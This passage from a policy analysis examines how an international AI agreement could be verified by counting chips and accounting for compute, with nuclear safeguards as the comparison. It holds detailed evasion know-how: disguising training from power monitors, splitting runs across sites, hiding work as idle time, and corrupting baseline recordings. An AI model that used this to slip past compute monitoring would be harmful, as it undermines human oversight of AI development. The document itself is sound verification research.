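| 1,000 | 230 | 19 hours |
| 100 | 2,277 | 190 hours |
| 16 | 13,404 | 1,117 hours |

The choice of threshold therefore matters more than the size of the inspectorate. Two inspectors could do 230 checks in little more than a day. Checking 13,404 chips would take one inspector about 140 working days, and the stock would have changed long before the inspector finished. A threshold of 17 H100s, the smallest cluster that the draft agreement forbids outside monitored sites, would require about 12,700 checks.

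Newer chips require more checks. If each chip at the site is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, seven missing chips are enough to exceed the limit, and inspectors need about 28,000 checks. Inspectors should also sample each type of chip separately, since a state would prefer to take the fastest ones.

Splitting the loss between sites would not help the state. If it takes 100 chips from each of ten sites with 100,000 chips each, and inspectors make 230 checks at every site, they have a 21% chance of detecting the loss at a given site. Their chance of detecting a loss at one or more sites is 90%, the same as if all 1,000 chips had come from one site. At a bulk nuclear facility, measurement errors add up along with the losses, but counting chips involves no measurement error.

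At the low thresholds, electronic identification would probably have to replace most of the manual checks. All 100,000 chips could answer a challenge within hours, and inspectors would visit only enough racks to confirm that the answers came from chips on the premises. The system would depend on the chips' keys staying secret, and an undetected weakness in one generation of chips could make the count unreliable at every site that uses them.

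Inspectors also have to look for chips that are not on the list, because checking a sample of registered chips can only reveal missing ones. Baker proposes that inspectors count the chips in server rooms, read the identifiers of some of them, check the building against its plans for hidden rooms, and watch the exits during the visit. Data centres would also have to keep each chip for a minimum period after delivery, so that an operator could not always claim to have just shipped the chips that inspectors asked to see.

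Some discrepancies will be clerical. If staff mistype one serial number in 10,000, a site with 100,000 chips will have about ten such errors, and someone can resolve most of them by checking the chips in their racks. Inspectors would record these errors as findings without accusing the site of wrongdoing. Ten unresolved errors would be a nuisance if the threshold were 1,000 chips, but they would be more than half of a 16-chip threshold, so inspectors would have to resolve nearly all of them before drawing a conclusion.

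Baker's estimate of the worldwide inspection workload also depends on the threshold. He assumed a stock of 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed in 2023, and a violation that needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. Inspectors would then have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year, compared with about 165,000 seals and other items for the IAEA, by his estimate. This supports his conclusion that the workload would be similar to the IAEA's. With the same stock and a threshold of 16 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 360 million chips a year.

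### When chips fail

A register of AI chips has to allow operators to remove chips that fail. Suppose 5% of the 100,000 chips at a site fail each year. If the operator declares 6%, it can move 1,000 working chips elsewhere that year, and the accounts will still balance.

Scher and colleagues would treat a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and would forbid owners to salvage parts without permission. This is much stricter than the treatment of nuclear waste. It is feasible because a broken chip, unlike plutonium in a waste tank, is still an object that an inspector can identify. However, someone would have to store thousands of broken chips until the next inspection.

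Baker suggests that either inspectors watch the destruction of old chips, with cameras as a backup, or the operator stores the chips until they are obsolete. Storage is cheaper and causes no disruption, but an obsolete chip still works and is only slow compared with newer ones. If algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, a chip stored for four years can help train a model that would have taken 39 times as much computation when the chip went into storage. Destruction is therefore safer, at least as long as algorithms keep improving at close to this rate.

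### How many layers of defence

Three studies consider how such checks would work together. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods and groups them by whose cooperation they need. A country can use five on its own: satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the consent of the country under suspicion. The last two, location tracking and automatic reports by the chips, need rules for how manufacturers build chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete, and they expect every method to have gaps that others must cover.

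Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The mechanisms most useful for a treaty are the least mature, but they mostly concern what chips compute, and counting chips is further along. For billing, cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, and Ansari regards those records as usable now. The records don't cover organisations that own their chips. Nobody has published how often power data would wrongly identify an ordinary data centre as an AI site.

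Baker makes the strongest claim. He describes a complete system, as an illustration rather than a recommendation, and counts at least five layers of defence against the use of many advanced chips at undeclared locations. At least two layers would detect secret production or removal from a declared site, at least two more would detect the chips at their destination, and the fifth is people who disclose the activity. He also counts inspections, cameras and people who disclose the activity as three layers of defence against tampering with chips at declared sites.

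Baker reasons that a chip at an undeclared location must have been made secretly or moved from a declared one. This is true only if the opening inventory was complete. A chip smuggled before the agreement began was made openly and was never at a declared location, so neither of the first two layers would detect it.

The layers are also not fully independent. Baker lists satellites, monitoring of equipment purchases and challenge inspections as ways to find an undeclared data centre. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspicious site, so inspectors first need some other reason to suspect it. Satellites are unlikely to pick out a site with 500 chips, which draw about 350 kilowatts. At a declared site, the inspected state controls access for both the inspectors and the cameras.

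If each of five independent layers had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, together they would detect it 97% of the time. Only purchase monitoring and human sources could detect 500 smuggled chips in an ordinary building, so the chance would fall to 75%. It would be lower still if the same secrecy defeated both, for instance because a small, loyal staff bought the equipment through existing government contracts.

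Baker's claim is more convincing for chips made after an agreement starts. Every route he considers for taking chips out of the system has at least two checks on it, and a state would have to take thousands of chips to train a leading model. His case is therefore strongest for a threshold in the thousands of chips and a register that starts before many more chips go to unrecorded locations.

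## Keeping an account of what the chips are used for

Inspectors can use a register to confirm that all 100,000 chips at a site are in their racks, but not to learn whether the chips were used over the past month to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. To find out, they could install instruments like those that record a research reactor's power, or they could try to balance the computing time as they would balance plutonium.

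### The chip-hour balance

For one site over one period, the balance is

unexplained remainder = chip-hours available − declared training − declared inference − idle time

A site with 100,000 chips has 100,000 × 8,760 = 876 million chip-hours a year. Suppose the operator declares 300 million for training, 450 million for inference and 120 million of idle time. The remaining 6 million chip-hours correspond to the material unaccounted for (MUF) at a plutonium plant.

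Because the operator could record hidden training as idle time, the balance is useful only if inspectors measure the three uses themselves. Suppose the combined error of these measurements has a standard deviation of 1% of the hours available, which is what the IAEA expects for plutonium at a reprocessing plant. For this site, that is 8.8 million chip-hours. The table shows the results of the usual significance test, with a false alarm probability of 1%, for hidden runs of different sizes. As before, we assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.

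| Hidden training run | Chip-hours needed | Share of the site's year | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.69 million | 0.08% | 1.2% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | 0.8% | 6% |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 35 million | 4% | 95% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | 8% | Almost certain |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 347 million | 40% | Almost certain |

The remainder of 6 million chip-hours would not raise an alarm, although it is nearly enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could not be hidden, because it would use two fifths of the site's capacity.

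Shorter balance periods help more here than at a plutonium plant, because chip-hours cannot be stored, so their balance has no opening or closing stock to estimate. With monthly balances, the site has 73 million chip-hours per period and an error of 0.73 million. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips takes 29 days. If it fell within one month, its chip-hours would be more than nine times the error.

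A patient state could train the same model on about 790 chips running all year. That would take 0.58 million chip-hours a month, and each monthly test would have a 6% chance of detecting it, the same as the annual test. Adding up the twelve monthly balances would raise the chance to 66% if their errors were independent, but it would stay at 6% if inspectors overestimated idle time by the same proportion every month.

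Smaller accounting areas have a similar effect. If the site consisted of ten halls with 10,000 chips each, a run confined to one hall would be about eight times as large as that hall's error. If a state spread the run evenly over all ten halls, adding up the halls would give a 57% chance of detection if their errors were independent, and 6% if they shared the same error. However, the chips would then have to exchange data between halls, which instruments on the connecting cables could record.

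### Measuring how much work the chips did

The 1% error is an assumption, and nobody has yet shown that inspectors could achieve it. The most direct way to measure use would be a meter inside each chip. Ansari notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, data traffic and power use. But these counters are meant for debugging, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to falsify them.

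Engineers have proposed meters that would be harder to defeat. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which tracks an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. The blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. A second design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors all the instructions and data going to and from the AI chip. Neither has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. If development began in April 2026, the chips would be widespread in late 2031 at the earliest, shortly before chip manufacturing becomes too dispersed to control on Ansari's central estimate.

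Power meters already exist, and inspectors could install them outside the chips. Wasil and colleagues suggested converting a site's energy use into an approximate number of FLOP, although they expected this to reveal only large violations. To test how good the conversion could be, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter could fail to rule out, as a share of what the machine could do in the same time.

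On an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, depending mainly on the number format. Even within one common format it varied twofold. A meter that records only total energy therefore cannot distinguish a few operations that each use a lot of energy from many that each use little.

Hidden work must fit within both the energy inspectors cannot explain and the time declared work leaves free. As declared work increases, inspectors have to allow for more energy, but less time is left. The worst case for inspectors is when declared work takes up 42% of the machine's capacity, leaving 58% free. Hidden work in a simpler number format, which runs twice as fast, could then amount to 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times the machine's capacity in the declared format.

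Real schedules may not reach this upper limit, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed one that hides at least 41%. The limit falls to 5.9% if inspectors have the most favourable access, including the right to re-run the declared work under the conditions they observed. If these percentages held for the whole site, 5.9% would be 52 million chip-hours, enough for seven runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 41%, the total would be 359 million, so even the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could go undetected if inspectors had only a power meter. The measurements come from individual chips, so the figures for a site are rough.

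A machine fully occupied with declared work has no capacity for hidden work, so idle time is the weakest entry in the balance. An operator could reduce idle time by switching off unneeded racks. Inspectors could then seal the racks' power supply, as the IAEA seals a store that nobody needs to enter. They would still have to check that the declared work took place, because they cannot confirm that from a power meter.

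### Telling training from inference

Instruments are much better at detecting what kind of work a chip is doing. During inference, a chip only runs the model forwards to produce an answer. During training, it also works backwards through the model to calculate corrections, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward run, and then updates the weights. These steps leave a pattern in the chip's power draw.

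Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used once-a-second readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and taught a program to separate training from all other work. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and improving the program to detect them. The program had a false alarm rate of about 3.1%. It needs readings that the chip's owner cannot falsify, which today's chips do not guarantee.

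In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100, so that they did not have to rely on the chip's own readings. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, including an idle chip. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training examples.

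Both programs learned from examples of training, so they might miss training that is disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but gave the program only recordings of declared work (inference and idle time). The program flags anything that looks different. In one test, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training among declared inference, some only five seconds long. The program found all of them, with a median delay of three seconds.

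A probe on every chip would be expensive, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) considers a single meter for a whole site. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate and then exchange results in step, about once a second, which gives the site's power draw a rhythm that inference lacks. A meter that takes two readings a second can follow this rhythm. The test used simulated power data because the researchers had no measurements from a real site.

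| Method | Tested on | Undisguised training detected | Training with the hardest disguise detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in chip readings | Nine types of chip | 99% | 43 to 87% |
| Current probe, with examples of training | One H200 | 94 to 100% | 48 to 88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Current probe, with declared work only | One H200 | 100% | At least 99.9% |
| Meter for a whole site | Simulated data | At least 96% in five minutes | 27% in five minutes, 87% over a day |

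Disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. An operator evading the site meter needed 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same quality, at least in small-scale training. With that much extra computation, a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need 13 to 25 million chip-hours instead of 6.9 million. The annual balance would have a 21 to 72% chance of detecting it, compared with 6% without the disguise.

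These results are encouraging, but the tests were easy. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading model, and nobody adapted the disguises to evade the program. The site meter detects a rhythm that training produces, so other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger it.

Kimpson's method also depends on honest recordings of declared work. When one kind of declared work was missing from the recordings, the program raised alarms almost constantly, so inspectors would notice the mistake. But if an operator secretly ran training during the recording, the program could miss later training without raising any alarms. Inspectors who estimate a reprocessing plant's usual measurement bias face the same danger if the state is already diverting plutonium.

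Data centres also do work unrelated to AI, such as climate simulation, and this work adds another entry to the balance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests moving it to ordinary processors, analysing its code or, if it isn't sensitive, showing it to inspectors. Moving it would be simplest for accounting, because the entry would disappear.

### Checking a sample instead of measuring the total

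Even 97 or 98% accuracy is too low for a balance. If a program mistook 3.1% of inference for training, a site that ran only inference would appear to have used 27 million chip-hours a year on training, about four times what a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs. Inspectors could subtract the expected number of mistakes, but they could reliably detect such a run only if they knew the site's error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points.

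They could instead use the same instruments for random checks, much as they sample containers in a plutonium store. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes up 0.8% of the site's chip-hours, so a check of a random chip at a random moment has a 0.8% chance of finding it. About 290 such checks a year would give a 90% chance of finding the run. For the same chance, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would require 28 checks, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP about 2,900.

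This works equally well whether the state finishes the run in three days or spreads it across every hall for a year. However, the operator must not be able to predict the checks or stop the work when one begins. A probe already in place can start recording without warning, but an inspector walking towards a rack alerts the operator.

False alarms are the main difficulty. At a rate of 3.1%, the 290 checks would produce about nine false alarms and only two or three real ones. At 0.6%, the rate Kimpson measured for inference, they would produce about two false alarms. Monitoring every chip all the time would produce far more. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, and at that rate 100,000 monitors would raise about 11,000 an hour. Inspectors would therefore need a separate way to find out what a flagged chip had been doing.

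### Training transcripts

Computation leaves no physical trace of its own, so Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed making the chips produce one. The scheme has five steps:

1. Each chip's built-in software occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in its memory. Security features in the hardware show that the chip is running this software.
2. The chip's owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
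3. Inspectors choose chips at random and collect their logs.
4. For each saved copy, the owner has to identify the transcript of the run that produced it.
5. The owner and inspectors check together, without revealing the contents, that training according to the transcript would have produced those weights. They also check that the run complied with the rules.

A saved copy that no transcript can explain would be evidence of a hidden run. It would be much more informative than a remainder in the chip-hour balance, because inspectors would have part of the forbidden model.

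The logs also last, so inspectors who missed a month could still find out what the chips did then. If a hidden run used 10,000 of the site's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 22 chips would have a 90% chance of including one that took part. For a slow run on 790 chips, inspectors would need to sample about 290 for the same chance. Both figures assume every chip kept its log and the sampled logs go back far enough.

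Some rules would concern more than the amount of computation. Shavit suggests, for instance, that inspectors could check whether the training data included code for cyberattacks. For this, they would need proof that the developer trained the model on the declared data and nothing else. Shavit treats such a proof as a new version of proof-of-learning, a technique that lets a developer prove that it carried out a particular training run. The developer must not be able to produce a false transcript that leads to the same weights, or it could show inspectors a harmless run in place of the real one.

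Shavit presents the scheme as a set of unsolved technical problems. It cannot cover the many older chips that lack the necessary security features, and it leaves out training on small numbers of chips and on consumer hardware. Most importantly, a state that could alter the software on its chips could remove the evidence, so the scheme is only as reliable as the security of the hardware.

### Re-running declared work

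Inspectors can also repeat a sample of the work the operator has declared. If the operator says that a chip answered certain questions with a certain model, running that model on those questions should give the same answers. But the operator could prepare the records afterwards to fit whatever inspectors ask for.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that would commit the operator to its records in advance. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and calculate a hash of all data passing through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal their contents. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would store the data.

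Later, inspectors pick hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a separate secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the results agree. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

so 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of revealing that 0.1% of the records are false. The number of checks does not depend on how much traffic there is. The electronic mailbox at fuel fabrication plants works on the same principle.

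Cankaya and colleagues designed the device for sites with around 100,000 chips and estimate that a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months, but nobody has built one yet. Repeating AI computations exactly is also difficult, because the same model can give slightly different results on the same input. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, and an operator might use that tolerance to hide information.

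The device is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the site, but it does not directly reveal the work. It relies on guards or cameras to prevent anyone from carrying data out on a drive or installing a secret connection. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps on the cables between chips to record the data used in training more directly.

Re-running work could also improve the chip-hour balance, but only if inspectors measured how long it takes. Suppose an operator declares that a training run took 50 million chip-hours, and inspectors re-run a sample and estimate that it needed only 43 million. The other 7 million would be enough for a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, even though the declared run was real. Overstating chip-hours is similar to inflating waste at a plutonium plant. The operator could also have run its software inefficiently, so inspectors would have to repeat the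 work on the same type of chip with the same software.

### Protecting trade secrets

AI developers have secrets to protect, including model weights, training methods and customers' data. Baker expects chip owners to oppose inspections because they fear spying and sabotage, but thinks the nuclear record shows that governments can manage this risk if the inspection methods reveal no data.

The closest nuclear precedent is the special accounting area around a hall of centrifuges. Cankaya and colleagues' device treats a data centre in much the same way, recording only what goes in and out. The operator can see everything the inspectors receive, and so can confirm that only hashes leave the site. The two sides do not have to trust the same processor.

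The precedent applies less well to computation. The uranium entering and leaving a centrifuge hall shows how much separation work took place, but the data entering and leaving a data centre do not show how much computation took place. The operator can also wait months before taking a trained model off the site. Inspectors would therefore also need information from inside, such as power readings or chip logs.

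Even a power reading can reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models, and even users' text. A probe that the operator accepts as a safeguard could therefore be used for industrial espionage. Less detailed recordings might solve this, since they presumably contain less to steal, although that would need testing. The program that Gargiulo and Kulp tested worked almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256, and the site meter needs just two readings a second.

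### Computation spread over many sites

Spreading hidden work over several sites helps a state evade a chip-hour balance, though taking chips from several sites instead of one gains it nothing. If the state splits a run of 10²⁵ FLOP evenly over ten sites with 100,000 chips each, the run uses 0.08% of each site's capacity. With a 1% error, the balance at each site would have a 1.2% chance of detecting this, barely more than its chance of a false alarm.

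Cloud companies could look for unusually large jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this method as unlikely to work against a state, which can divide one large job into many small ones. Ansari reports that programs that recognise training also become less accurate when the work is spread over several providers.

Checks on individual chips are less sensitive to this. A random check that can recognise training works whatever the size of the job. The ten sites would need about 2,900 checks between them for a 90% chance of finding the run, ten times as many as a single site, because the hidden run is a tenth as large a share of the total. Rahman and Tajdari's program still detected at least 99.6% of the training divided among several chips, although they tested no more than eight chips together.

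But inspectors who found training at one site would not know how large the whole run was. They would have to compare transcripts and records from all the sites, and a cloud company would see only its own part. Splitting a run also has drawbacks for the state, because the sites must exchange data and more people are likely to know about the project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom could report a violation.

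### Continuous monitoring in the draft agreement

Under the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would start with ongoing physical access to the chips in monitored sites, and would not rely on a yearly balance. Their first task would be to find out whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Meanwhile, the countries in the agreement would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips, so that owners could use them more freely with fewer inspections.

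The draft's low thresholds make this necessary. The site with 100,000 chips could reach the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in about four minutes and the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. A 1% error in the site's annual balance would be nearly 13 times as large as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

The draft partly suits the available instruments because it mainly restricts training and lets people keep using existing models. Inspectors would therefore often need to know only whether a chip is training, and the experiments suggest they can determine this fairly well. But small training runs would remain legal, so detecting training would not by itself prove a violation. Inspectors would also need transcripts or reliable meters to establish which run the chip was working on and how much computation that run had used in total.

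Keeping two inspectors on each of three daily shifts for continuous access would also take 2,190 person-days a year at one site. That is within the 2,683 that the IAEA's template agreement would allow at the large reprocessing plant, but the world has far more large data centres than large reprocessing plants.
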